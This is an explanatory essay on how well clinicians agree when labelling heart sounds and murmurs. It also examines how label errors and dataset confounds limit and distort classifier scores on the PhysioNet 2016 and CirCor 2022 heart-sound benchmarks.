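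The last figure is surprisingly low, because for that question the physicians all read the same short note on each patient's complaints and known diagnoses, such as chest pain or heart failure, which could have made their answers more alike. But a judgement of "pathological" combines several uncertain ones: whether there is a murmur, whether it is innocent, whether the rhythm is regular, and how much weight to give the patient's history. Two physicians who hear the same faint murmur can still disagree on the rest. A dataset labelled "normal" and "abnormal" by ear therefore probably has noisier labels than one labelled for murmurs, even if the same people label both.

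Agreement was lowest when listeners had to tell an ejection click from a split first heart sound (S1). A bicuspid aortic valve, which has two flaps from birth instead of the usual three, can click as it opens just after S1. In healthy children, S1 itself can be split because the mitral and tricuspid valves close at slightly different times. Both produce two brief sounds in quick succession, but only the click is a sign of a valve that needs following up. Hoeting, McCracken and colleagues (2017), in *Systolic ejection click versus split first heart sound*, played 21 paediatric cardiologists three recordings of clicks and two of split sounds from a children's heart clinic. The cardiologists recognised 38% of the clicks and 41% of the split sounds. None got all five right, and the kappa among them was 0.01.

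With a kappa that low, any two of these cardiologists agreed about half the time, as expected by chance. Their kappa for agreement with the correct answers was −0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.08. Because that interval includes zero, the cardiologists may just have been guessing, and Hoeting and colleagues go too far in describing the accuracy as worse than chance. Cardiologists with ten or more years' experience did no better than the rest. The bigger problem is that the study used only five recordings, so one or two misleading ones could have produced most of the result. The study is good evidence that these specialists could not tell these five sounds apart, but weaker evidence about clicks in general.

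The American College of Cardiology's *Cardiologists Fail to Identify Basic and Advanced Murmurs* (2015) reports the largest test, in which Michael Barrett asked 1,098 cardiologists at the college's annual meetings between 2011 and 2014 to name the valve problem. The 980 who took the basic set, which covered narrowed and leaking aortic and mitral valves, got 48% right on average. The 932 who took the advanced set, which covered combined lesions, bicuspid valves and prolapsed mitral valves, got 66%.

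In Barrett's test, someone who clearly heard a systolic murmur but attributed it to the wrong valve would score zero on that recording, even though they would have correctly labelled it "murmur present". The 48% therefore doesn't mean that cardiologists missed half of all murmurs, though people sometimes cite it that way. The test also didn't measure agreement between listeners.

The higher score on the advanced set is odd. Participants could choose their set, but better listeners choosing the advanced one can explain little of the difference, because at least 814 participants must have taken both. The order in which they took the tests may matter more. Each test came with about 90 minutes of training, so anyone who had already trained on the basic murmurs would have started the advanced test with recent practice. An earlier poster from the same group, *Accurate Murmur Recognition by Cardiologists*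 by Nawaz, Martinez and Barrett, shows the same pattern, with scores of 43% for basic murmurs, 61% for intermediate and 74% for advanced.

After the training, in which participants heard each murmur 400 times while looking at phonocardiograms and other images, scores rose to 88% on the basic set and 93% on the advanced one. The second test used recordings from different patients. The results call for caution because Barrett developed the training program, the college offers it, and the second test came immediately after the training. MDedge's *Most cardiologists flunk auscultation skills test* (2015) adds that all the participants were volunteers. A co-investigator also said the findings confirmed that cardiologists' skills had eroded over time, but a rise in scores within one afternoon can't show what cardiologists could do decades ago.

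Still, a gain of 40 percentage points is hard to dismiss. The information must have been in the sound, and the cardiologists had lacked practice in recognising it. If that is true of annotators too, training them together on the same examples should reduce their disagreement. There is a hint of this in the Tromsø survey. The two annotators whose labels Waaler and colleagues used reached a kappa of 0.717, higher than any of Andersen's three groups. They were apparently the same two GPs who had worked through Andersen's first 400 recordings together.

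### Children and hand-picked cases

*Heart murmurs recorded by a sensor based electronic stethoscope* (Dahl, Hasvold and colleagues, 2002) reports the best agreement. Four paediatric cardiologists at different Norwegian hospitals listened to recordings of 47 children on CD and classified each case as no murmur, innocent murmur or pathological murmur. Each child appeared two or three times in random order, making 100 cases in total. The average kappa was 0.81 between listeners and 0.87 between one listener's repeated answers to the same case.

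A Norwegian version of the paper, by Dahl, Hasvold and colleagues (2003), in *Kan hjertebilyder evalueres med telemedisin?*, gives the figures for each listener.

| Listener | Kappa with own other answers | Kappa with each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.78–0.89 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.79–0.88 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.77–0.89 |
| D | 0.73 | 0.77–0.80 |

Listener D agreed slightly better with each colleague than with D's own other answers to the same recordings. These differences are well within the margin of error, but there is no sign that D had a different idea of what a pathological murmur sounds like, and D's inconsistency is enough to explain the disagreement with colleagues.

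Andersen and colleagues suggest that the high kappas might mean murmurs are easier to recognise in children than in adults. This is plausible, since a child's thinner chest lets more of the sound through. The Turkish school study is consistent with this, finding a kappa of 0.77 for any murmur among randomly chosen children. But the clicks and split sounds that 21 specialists had trouble with also came from children, so not every heart sound is easy to recognise in children.

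The Norwegian listeners also had much more information than Andersen's. They heard up to five positions on each child's chest, where Andersen's listeners heard one, and they read the child's age, symptoms and other clinical signs. Some of their agreement may therefore come from the notes, which a classifier that receives only the sound would not have.

Of the 40 innocent murmurs on the CD, 32 were Still's murmur, a common childhood murmur with a distinctive vibrating quality. Of the 40 pathological murmurs, 17 came from a hole between the ventricles, which often makes a loud murmur. A listener who knew these two sounds well could have sorted nearly half the CD. Pathological murmurs also made up 40% of the cases, whereas only four of the 103 children with murmurs referred to the Tromsø hospital in the previous two years had a heart defect.

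The mix of cases on the CD could by itself account for much of the high kappa. On average, the four listeners recognised pathological cases with a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 98.2%. Two such listeners with independent errors would have a kappa of about 0.80 for "pathological or not" on the CD. If only 4% of cases were pathological, as in the hospital's own clinic, their kappa would drop to about 0.59 with the same sensitivity and specificity. Dahl and colleagues also note that the four knew the referrals were fictitious and may have been less careful as a result.

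Finley, Warren and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing children's heart sounds at a distance with digital recordings*, had three cardiologists judge the systolic murmurs of 55 children as innocent or pathological, and checked the diagnoses with echocardiography. Sensitivity ranged from 87% to 100% and specificity from 82% to 88%. Here too the cases were far from typical, because 38 of the 55 murmurs were pathological. All the children had a murmur, so the cardiologists did not have to decide whether a faint noise was a murmur, which was the only judgement tested in Andersen's main comparison.

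### The quality of the recordings

Poor recordings are harder to judge, and studies differ in how many they keep. Andersen and colleagues replaced only the worst recordings. The telemedicine study used whatever sound the nurse captured from 70 consecutive patients who were acutely ill at home. This is closer to what a classifier would receive in use, and it may partly explain why the study's seven experienced specialists agreed about murmurs no better than Andersen's GPs did.

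The seven specialists agreed little on which recordings were bad, with a kappa for technical quality of only 0.199. This makes it hard to reduce disagreement by removing bad recordings before anyone labels the rest. Part of the low agreement may come from the questionnaire's graded answers, because Fleiss' kappa treats "good" against "very good" as a complete disagreement, just like "good" against "bad". Even so, a label such as "unusable" or "unknown" is also one listener's opinion, and a dataset filtered by one person will contain a different selection of cases from one filtered by somebody else.

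The specialists agreed even less (kappa 0.011) on whether the heart sounded abnormally distant, which can be a sign of fluid around the heart. The researchers think low-pitched sounds may be harder to judge, since the same specialists had a kappa of 0.704 for wheezing, which is high-pitched. Kappa may also have been low because very few of the patients had distant heart sounds.

Strict filtering of recordings can make listeners look very consistent. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world evaluation of the Stemoscope electronic tele-auscultation system*, asked three cardiologists to examine 57 patients in person and to judge recordings of them. Each cardiologist's two sets of findings agreed on 89% to 92% of the recordings, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.83. In a similar comparison, the single cardiologist in the older study that Andersen and colleagues cite had a kappa of 0.58. However,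 Fan and colleagues kept only 254 of their 285 recordings. They also excluded four other patients because of poor recordings. Most of those four had heart sounds that were extremely quiet even through an ordinary stethoscope, and cardiologists are most likely to give two different answers about such patients.

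## How label errors limit a classifier's measured score

When two listeners disagree about whether a recording contains a murmur, one of them is presumably wrong. A benchmark that takes its labels from either listener will then contain errors, and a classifier will be marked wrong for some correct answers. A short calculation gives the expected loss in score, but several of its assumptions about how people make mistakes do not hold for real listeners.

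### The ceiling for a yes-or-no label

The label error rate, e, is the share of recordings whose label differs from the truth. A perfect classifier's output differs from the label only where the label is wrong, so label errors limit its expected score to 1 − e. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores about 90%.

Most classifiers also make mistakes of their own. Suppose a classifier gives the true answer for a fraction a of recordings, and its errors are independent of the label's, so it is no more likely to be wrong where the label is wrong than anywhere else. It matches the label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its expected score is therefore

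a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%. This score is the sum of the 85.5% of recordings where the classifier and the label are both right and the 0.5% where both are wrong.

Chen, Ye and colleagues proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) that no classifier's expected score can exceed 1 − e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. They also proved that a classifier whose expected score approaches this ceiling must approach perfect accuracy. The proof allows any number of possible answers but assumes that the correct label is always the most likely one. It also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer, so that a faint murmur is no more likely to be mislabelled than a loud one. Andersen's listeners did much better on distinct murmurs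 than on faint ones, so this second assumption is false for heart sounds.

### From agreement to error rate

Nobody can count the wrong labels in a benchmark without knowing the truth, but the agreement between two annotators gives a clue. If both have the same error rate e and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate A is

A = (1 − e)² + e²

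and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree on 80% of recordings, each mislabels about 11.3% of them, and the ceiling is 88.7%. *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings* (Lehner, 2015) gives general versions of these formulas for questions with more than two answers.

| Agreement between two annotators | Error rate of each | Ceiling against one annotator's labels | Error rate of a majority of three |
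|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18.4% | 81.6% | 8.9% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.2% |

The last column assumes three such annotators who vote on every recording. The vote is wrong only if at least two of them err, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³.

In every row, the ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because a mistake by either annotator can make the two disagree, while a perfect classifier is marked wrong only where the annotator who supplied the labels made a mistake. The agreement rate is the expected score of another annotator with the same skill, so a classifier more accurate than the annotators should exceed it.

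A classifier can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, although many researchers have treated agreement between annotators as the limit on its performance. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that this agreement approximates an upper bound. Richie, Grover and Tsui tested this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022). They simulated two annotators who labelled each case partly at random, with the same probabilities, and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new cases, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, and the model's average kappa with them was about 0.35. The model always gave the more probable answer, so it disagreed with an annotator only when that annotator had given the less probable one.

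### The ceiling for sensitivity and specificity

A single error rate does not distinguish missed murmurs from falsely reported ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recordings contain a murmur, and the annotator has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The annotator misses 30 of the 200 murmurs and reports a murmur in 40 of the 800 normal recordings.

The benchmark now has 210 recordings labelled "murmur present". A perfect detector reports a murmur in 170 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 170/210, or 81%. It reports no murmur in 760 of the 790 recordings labelled "murmur absent", which gives a specificity of 96%. The ceiling for AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, about 0.89.

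When the detector is right and the annotator is wrong, the annotator's false alarm is counted as a miss by the detector, and the annotator's miss is counted as a false alarm. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes this effect and gives computer diagnosis as an example. When researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct, the computer appears to make more errors than it really does.

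The maximum measured sensitivity also depends heavily on how common murmurs are. The table shows a perfect detector's results against the same annotator in three collections.

| Recordings with a true murmur | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity | 47% | 81% | 94% |
| Measured specificity | 99% | 96% | 86% |
| Measured accuracy | 94.5% | 93% | 90% |

Where only 5% of recordings contain a murmur, a 5% false-alarm rate in the labeling produces more false murmur labels than true ones. A perfect classifier scored against those labels appears to miss over half the murmurs, although its measured accuracy is still high. In the Turkish school study, if the cardiologist was always right about which murmurs were pathological, a perfect classifier would have had a sensitivity of only about 35% against the family physicians' labels.

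### Comparing classifiers on imperfect labels

The expected score also equals e + (1 − 2e)a. If two classifiers have true accuracies a₁ and a₂, their expected scores differ by (1 − 2e)(a₁ − a₂). When e is 11.3%, the gap shrinks to about 77% of its true size. Classifiers that are really 90% and 95% accurate would score about 81% and 85%. Their order stays the same unless the labels are wrong at least half the time.

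A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from luck. The number of recordings needed to detect it grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², so in this example a test set would need about two thirds more recordings than one with perfect labels. Adding those recordings is often less work than getting a second expert opinion on every recording, which would double the labelling. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assumed a known mislabelling rate and independent errors, and found that surprisingly few noisy test cases can be equivalent to one perfectly labelled case.

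Working out a classifier's true accuracy from its score is much harder. If the label error rate e were known exactly, the formula could be rearranged to give a = (score − e) / (1 − 2e), but small errors in e change the result a lot. A score of 85% implies a true accuracy of about 92% if 8% of the labels are wrong, and about 99% if 14% are. Few heart-sound benchmarks have enough repeated labels to distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 14%.

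Label errors can also change how classifiers rank if annotators make one kind of error more often than the other. In the example with 200 murmurs among 1,000 recordings, suppose one classifier has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and another has 68% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Their true accuracies are 91.0% and 90.4%, but against the annotator's labels they score 85.1% and 85.6%, so the less accurate classifier scores higher. The theorem by Chen and colleagues guarantees only that a perfect classifier has the highest expected score, not that imperfect ones are ranked correctly.

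Label errors may also account for only a small part of a classifier's shortfall. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) used a second labeller to check this for a classifier called Laya. Laya was wrong on 39.9% of the 37 test items on which the two labellers differed and 12.2% of the rest. Because the labellers seldom differed, only about 15 of Laya's 140 errors were on disputed items. This kind of check takes little work and is worth doing before attributing the shortfall to label errors, but it can't find items that both labellers got wrong in the same way.

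### Mistakes that listeners share

Suppose that 80 of the 200 murmurs in the collection are so faint that every listener misses them, and that listeners also make independent errors on 3% of the other 920 recordings. Two of these listeners agree on 94.6% of the recordings. The agreement formula gives an error rate of 2.8%, but each listener actually mislabels 10.8% of the recordings. A majority vote of three listeners only lowers this to 8.2%, because all three miss the same 80 murmurs.

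Shared mistakes can also reverse the ranking of classifiers. In this example, a perfect classifier scores 89.2% against one listener's labels. A classifier that misses all 80 faint murmurs but makes no other errors has a true accuracy of 92%, yet it scores 97.2% against the same labels, so anyone choosing by benchmark score would pick it over the perfect classifier.

The example is extreme, but listeners probably share some mistakes. Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients, and that some patients are harder for everyone to classify because their disease is borderline. Both effects make listeners agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, so the error rates calculated from their agreement are too low.

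Andersen's results are consistent with listeners sharing mistakes. The agreement formula, applied to the kappas between listeners, gives error rates of at most about 12% for cardiologists and 16% for GPs and students. All three groups disagreed with the reference more often than that: cardiologists on 16% of recordings, GPs on 19% and students on 21%. Shared mistakes could explain these gaps, but so could errors in the reference, and with groups this small, much of the difference could be due to chance.

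The rate at which two annotators agree limits how accurate they can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes only that annotators' errors are independent or tend to coincide. If two annotators are equally accurate, the probability that both are right is then at least the square of their accuracy, which is what it would be if their errors were independent. They always agree when both are right, so their accuracy can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate. With 80% agreement, each annotator's accuracy is at most about 89%, so at least about 11% of their labels are wrong. Low agreement is therefore strong evidence of bad labels, but two annotators can agree on every recording and share every mistake, so high agreement is only weak evidence that the labels are good.

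### Classifiers that learn an annotator's habits

A classifier trained on imperfect labels can become more accurate than the labels. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has eight possible inputs. Each time an input appears, it has a one-in-four chance of getting a wrong label. A classifier that fits eight training labels perfectly gets only 75% of the inputs right, because it has also learned the wrong labels. With 32 labels, most inputs appear several times with conflicting labels. The classifier that fits these best predicts the more common label for each input, and in their example it gets all eight right.

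This also happens outside simulations. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users' feedback or other people's judgement have higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source.

With more training data, random label errors average out, but the classifier also learns any mistake the annotator makes consistently. If one person supplies all the labels and never reports faint murmurs, the classifier can learn to miss them too. Its errors are no longer independent of the label errors, so its score can exceed the ceiling.

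The models in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) scored above the usual 82% to 88% agreement between experts on TUAB, a collection of brain-wave recordings labelled normal or abnormal. The paper suggests that this is because a model can learn to copy the judgement of one rater or team. But if the raters' errors are independent, 88% agreement corresponds to a ceiling of about 94% on the measured score. A score between 88% and 94% could therefore come from a model that is more accurate than the raters, and only a score above 94% would be hard to explain without copying.

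Researchers draw opposite conclusions from a classifier that outscores people. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a classifier that does better than a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset. Xu and colleagues treat a high enough score as evidence that the classifier is more accurate than the average annotator. They assume that where the label is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat the mistake. A classifier that had learned to ignore faint murmurs would break this assumption. Neither conclusion is safe until someone checks the disputed recordings by other means.

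The prize-winning murmur algorithm in the 2022 competition reached an AUC of 0.947. If the physiologist's errors had been random and as frequent as in the earlier example, where murmurs were about as common, the expected AUC of even the best algorithm would have been at most about 0.89. Either the physiologist made fewer errors than in that example, or the algorithm had learned to repeat some of the physiologist's errors. We can't tell which from the AUC alone.

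### Listeners with different thresholds

Two listeners can also disagree without either mishearing anything. Suppose both rank a set of recordings in the same order, from no trace of a murmur to a very loud one. One reports a murmur in the top 30%, while the other ignores the faintest sounds and reports a murmur only in the top 20%. They agree on 90% of the recordings. The other 10% contain faint sounds that both can hear but only the first listener considers worth reporting.

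If two listeners rank recordings identically by how audible the murmur is, but one reports a murmur in the top 20% and the other in the top 30%, they agree on 90% of the recordings. Their error rates can't be calculated until someone decides how faint a sound still counts as a murmur. The stricter listener makes all the errors if the correct cutoff is 30%, and the other listener makes them all if it is 20%. A classifier that reports a murmur in the top 25% agrees with each listener on 95% of the recordings, which is more than the listeners agree with each other.

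Richie and colleagues found the same effect in a second set of simulations. They varied the annotators' thresholds and consistency, how much of the annotators' information the model lacked, and whether the model always gave the more probable answer or answered as randomly as the annotators did. The model agreed with the annotators better than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. Among models that always gave the more probable answer, only one failed to do so. It lacked the most information, and its annotators were highly consistent and had identical thresholds. The model's advantage generally grew as the thresholds moved apart.

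These simulations show that agreement between annotators isn't a strict limit, but they give little evidence of how often real classifiers will exceed it. The model's mathematical form closely matched the rule that generated the labels, so its task was far easier than learning from a noisy chest recording. However, Richie and colleagues cite 20 real systems, in six papers, that outperformed agreement between annotators.

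Differences in how certain listeners must be before reporting a gallop probably explain some of their disagreement, such as the very different rates at which two of Ishmail's observers reported an S3. An agreed threshold could fix that, but retraining the observers' hearing might not.

### Estimating error rates without a perfect reference

The agreement formula assumes that both annotators are equally accurate and that they miss murmurs as often as they raise false alarms. Without these assumptions, two annotators aren't enough to estimate accuracy. There are five unknowns: each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, and the true murmur rate. The annotators' yes-or-no answers can combine in four ways, and since the shares of recordings in these four groups must add up to 100%, they provide only three independent numbers.

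A third annotator solves the problem. There are now seven unknowns, but the answers can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent numbers. Statisticians call this approach latent-class analysis, because the true class of each case is latent, or hidden. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do the calculation, which for heart sounds would work as follows:

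1. Use the majority vote as a provisional answer for each recording.
2. Estimate the murmur rate and each listener's sensitivity and specificity from the provisional answers.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each recording contains a murmur, giving more weight to the more reliable listeners.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose the current estimates are a murmur rate of 20% and, for every listener, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. If two of three listeners report a murmur in a recording, the probability that it contains one is about 92%. If only one listener reports a murmur, the probability is about 10%. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", but it runs quickly on modern computers.

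Three radiologists checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lung lining, and Walter and Irwig applied latent-class analysis to their readings. All three agreed on 91% of the men, yet they individually missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases. Only about 5% of the men had thickening, which kept agreement high. The small number of cases also made the estimates imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. A heart-sound collection with few murmurs would have the same problem.

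Hui and Walter found a way to estimate error rates with only two tests, by using both in two populations with different rates of disease. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns: two error rates for each test and one disease rate for each population. Each population supplies three independent numbers, so there are as many numbers as unknowns. As an example, they compared two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the tine, in 555 people from a US school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients in the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis had been proved by growing the bacteria, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the tine test 3.3%.

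That match is encouraging, but the method would be riskier for murmurs because it assumes equal error rates in both groups. If two cardiologists labeled recordings from a heart clinic and a primary school, where murmur rates differ, the murmurs in the clinic would probably be louder, so the cardiologists would miss fewer of them there than at the school.

Both methods also assume that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is much less reasonable for two people listening to the same faint sound. If two of three listeners make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look too accurate, and the third may look less accurate for correctly disagreeing. Walter and Irwig raise the possibility that the radiologist who seemed least accurate in their own results had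 only differed from two colleagues who made similar errors.

A fourth listener makes it possible to test for some shared mistakes. The labels then provide 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, and the six spare ones can be used to test how well the model fits. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) describes a related check, which solves the problem separately for each group of three raters. If the groups give inconsistent answers, the errors are probably correlated. Walter and Irwig warn that tests of fit may have little power to detect such correlations. Neither check reliably finds a mistake that every listener makes. If all four miss the same 80 faint murmurs, each group of three will give nearly the same answer, and the method will count those recordings as normal.

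## How the public heart-sound benchmarks were labelled

Latent-class methods need several people's labels for the same recordings, but the two largest public heart-sound collections have only one label per case. PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, released both for competitions. In the 2016 collection, the label indicates whether the person had heart disease. In CirCor, the collection behind the 2022 competition, one person decided by listening which patients had a murmur.

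### Healthy people and patients in the 2016 collection

Entrants in the 2016 competition had to write a program that could decide, from one short recording at a single position on the chest, whether to refer someone to an expert. Clifford, Liu and colleagues describe the data in *Classification of Normal/Abnormal Heart Sound Recordings* as 4,430 recordings of 1,072 people. The recordings came from eight databases that seven research groups had built over more than a decade.

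The organisers kept the labels that came with the databases, which all followed the same general rule that a recording was "normal" if it came from a healthy person and "abnormal" if it came from a heart patient. Liu, Springer and colleagues (2016), in *Classification of Heart Sound Recordings*, report that the patients had a confirmed cardiac diagnosis, typically a valve defect or coronary artery disease (narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart muscle).

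These are disease labels, but researchers often describe them as if doctors had judged the sounds. Clifford and colleagues themselves say they scored entries against "manual expert annotations", and *DTF-STCANet*, which presents a newer classifier, says that expert doctors classified the recordings as healthy or harmful. The difference matters because a patient with coronary artery disease may have no murmur, and a patient with a leaking valve may have one that is inaudible where the microphone was placed. A cardiologist who called either recording normal would have heard it correctly but be marked wrong. A healthy child with an innocent murmur has the opposite mismatch, an audible murmur with a normal label. Scores on this collection are therefore limited by how much heart disease is audible in a short clip and by any wrong diagnoses in the original databases, rather than directly by disagreement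 between listeners.

A third class, "unsure", was for recordings with poor signal quality, not for doubtful diagnoses. A program rated the signal quality of each recording, and a researcher then corrected the ratings by looking at the waveforms. Recordings that this researcher considered too poor were labelled "unsure", but the label files in PhysioNet's *Classification of Heart Sound Recordings* still include their disease labels. In the training part of source c, for example, four of the 31 recordings are marked as poor quality, and all four came from patients.

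A program's score was the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Only the right answer earned credit on a clear recording, but "unsure" also earned credit on a poor one.

| Source | Competition set | Abnormal | Normal | Unsure | Abnormal, as a share of clear recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Training | 276 | 116 | 17 | 70% |
| b | Both | 105 | 395 | 195 | 21% |
| c | Both | 29 | 11 | 5 | 73% |
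| d | Both | 37 | 37 | 5 | 50% |
| e | Both | 205 | 2,544 | 188 | 7% |
| f | Training | 31 | 78 | 5 | 28% |
| g | Test | 21 | 95 | 0 | 18% |
| i | Test | 21 | 12 | 2 | 64% |

### Scoring well without hearing disease

Source e supplied 69% of the test recordings, and very few of them were abnormal. A program could recognise recordings from source e, perhaps by their background hiss, and label them "normal" and all others "abnormal" without using the heart sounds. On the clear test recordings, it would have a sensitivity of 61%, a specificity of 77% and a score of 0.69. The organisers' sample classifier, which used the timing of the heart sounds, scored 0.71 on the full test set.

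A program could infer even more from the recording devices. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, by Andrew McDonald, Mark Gales and Anurag Agarwal, points out that the largest source in the collection, source e, used different devices for patients and healthy people. If that split was complete, a program that could also tell the two devices apart would find all the patients in that source. Its score on the clear test recordings would rise to 0.89, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 77%. The winning entry scored 0.860, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 78%, but this score doesn't show whether it worked by recognising devices.

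Agarwal had also entered the 2016 competition, with Edmund Kay, and came third with a score of 0.852. *Recent advances in heart sound analysis* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that the pair's score dropped to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, when they left source e out of the training data because its sensor differed from the others. Differences between sensors probably explain part of the drop. But leaving out source e also removed about two thirds of the training recordings, including most of those from healthy people, and that alone could have caused much of the drop.

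Other results suggest that programs learned to recognise the sources of the recordings. When Clifford and colleagues trained the sample classifier on all but one of the training sources and tested it on the one left out, scores averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.47 to 0.86. Another entry classified every recording from source c correctly and did extremely well on source e. On sources g and i, which were absent from the training data, it classified nearly every recording as normal, although nearly two thirds of the clear recordings from source i were abnormal.

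In this collection, the share of abnormal recordings ranged from 7% to 73% between sources, so adding sources gave programs more ways to guess the label from where a recording came from. *Enhanced heart sound classification using Mel frequency cepstral coefficients* takes the opposite view, that confounding variables are "not a concern" because the recordings cover so many ages, places and stethoscopes, but that variety helps only if it is unrelated to the label.

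### One physiologist's murmurs

CirCor avoids the device problem because its makers recorded everyone with the same model of electronic stethoscope. According to Reyna and colleagues, one cardiac physiologist labelled the murmurs without the clinical notes. The physiologist also recorded each murmur's position, timing, shape, pitch, quality and grade. The weakness of these labels is that nobody labelled the murmurs a second time, so inter-rater agreement cannot be calculated.

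Oliveira and colleagues also had two physiologists correct the computer's marks for the start and end of each heart sound, but this work can't be used to measure agreement between listeners because the two worked on separate recordings and never checked each other's marks. Intra-rater agreement can't be measured either. The 116 patients who came to both screening campaigns were recorded again the second time, about a year later, so any change in label could reflect a change in the patient or the recording.

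Agreement figures from other studies are a poor substitute, because they vary widely and nobody knows where in that range this physiologist would fall. Reyna and colleagues accept that different or additional annotators would probably have produced different labels. On the competition's website, they encouraged participants to relabel the data and said they might provide consensus labels later.

The physiologist labelled murmurs as "present", "absent" or "unknown". The meaning of "unknown", which covers 7.6% of cases, is unclear. Reyna and colleagues say it marks patients for whom the annotator was unsure whether there was a murmur. Oliveira and colleagues say two physiologists independently rated the quality of the recordings, and that those of 119 participants fell short of the standard. These are apparently the same patients, since 119 is 7.6% of the 1,568 cases. But poor quality isn't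 the same as doubt about a murmur, because a listener can be unsure about a faint sound in a clean recording or clearly hear a loud murmur over a baby's crying.

McDonald and colleagues call the "unknown" label subjective because it depends heavily on how the annotator listened. They also suggest that a program may be able to classify some recordings that a person cannot, for example by using frequencies too low to hear.

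### What the 2022 murmur score rewards

Reyna and colleagues ranked the murmur entries by a weighted accuracy:

score = (5 × p + 3 × u + a) / (5 × P + 3 × U + A)

P, U and A are the numbers of patients whom the physiologist labelled "present", "unknown" and "absent". The lowercase letters are the numbers in each group whom the program labelled the same way. Patients labelled "present" count five times as much as those labelled "absent" because a missed diagnosis generally does more harm than a false alarm.

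In the hidden test set, 20.8% of patients had the label "present", 7.3% "unknown" and 71.9% "absent". A program that answers "present" for everyone scores about 0.525. Two of the ranked entries got exactly that score with an ordinary accuracy of 20.8%, so they evidently did this. A program that matched the physiologist's label for every "present" and "absent" patient but never answered "unknown" would score 0.889.

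The weights also penalize an accurate program more for the physiologist's false alarms than for the murmurs the physiologist misses. A program that correctly answers "absent" loses five points if the physiologist marked a murmur that isn't there, but a program that correctly reports a murmur the physiologist missed loses only one. The formula was meant to penalize missed murmurs heavily, but it scores answers against the physiologist's label, so a correct "absent" counts as a missed murmur when the label is wrongly "present".

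McDonald and colleagues give enough detail to show where their algorithm lost points. They tested it on the public training data by cross-validation, in which each patient is classified by a version of the algorithm that was not trained on that patient.

| Physiologist's label | Patients | Same label from the algorithm | Points per patient | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 179 | 166 | 5 | 65 |
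| Unknown | 68 | 21 | 3 | 141 |
| Absent | 695 | 539 | 1 | 156 |

The algorithm scored 0.798. Murmurs it failed to report accounted for 18% of the lost points, while the "unknown" patients, who made up 7% of the total, accounted for 39%. To recover that 39%, the algorithm would have had to predict which recordings this physiologist would find too poor to judge, rather than detect murmurs better.

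Quiet murmurs were harder for the algorithm to detect, as they are for people. It detected 87.5% of the patients with a grade 1 murmur and all of those with a grade 2 or 3 murmur.

### The 2022 results

The organisers received 53 working entries and ranked 40 of them. The best weighted accuracy for murmurs was 0.780. That team's code failed a later check, so first prize went to McDonald and colleagues, whose entry had scored 0.776. Reyna and colleagues then trained a program to combine the answers of 14 entries, which raised the best score only slightly, to 0.790.

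The highest AUC among the ranked entries was 0.897, from a team that came joint ninth. McDonald and colleagues' algorithm got 0.947 on the public data with the "unknown" patients left out, so the two figures aren't comparable. The official AUC apparently averages over all three labels, and by that measure the same algorithm got 0.757 on the hidden test set.

The competition's second task was to predict the disease labels, which other experts had assigned from the full clinical work-up. Scores were much lower. The winning entry, also from McDonald and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.693 and an ordinary accuracy of 60%.

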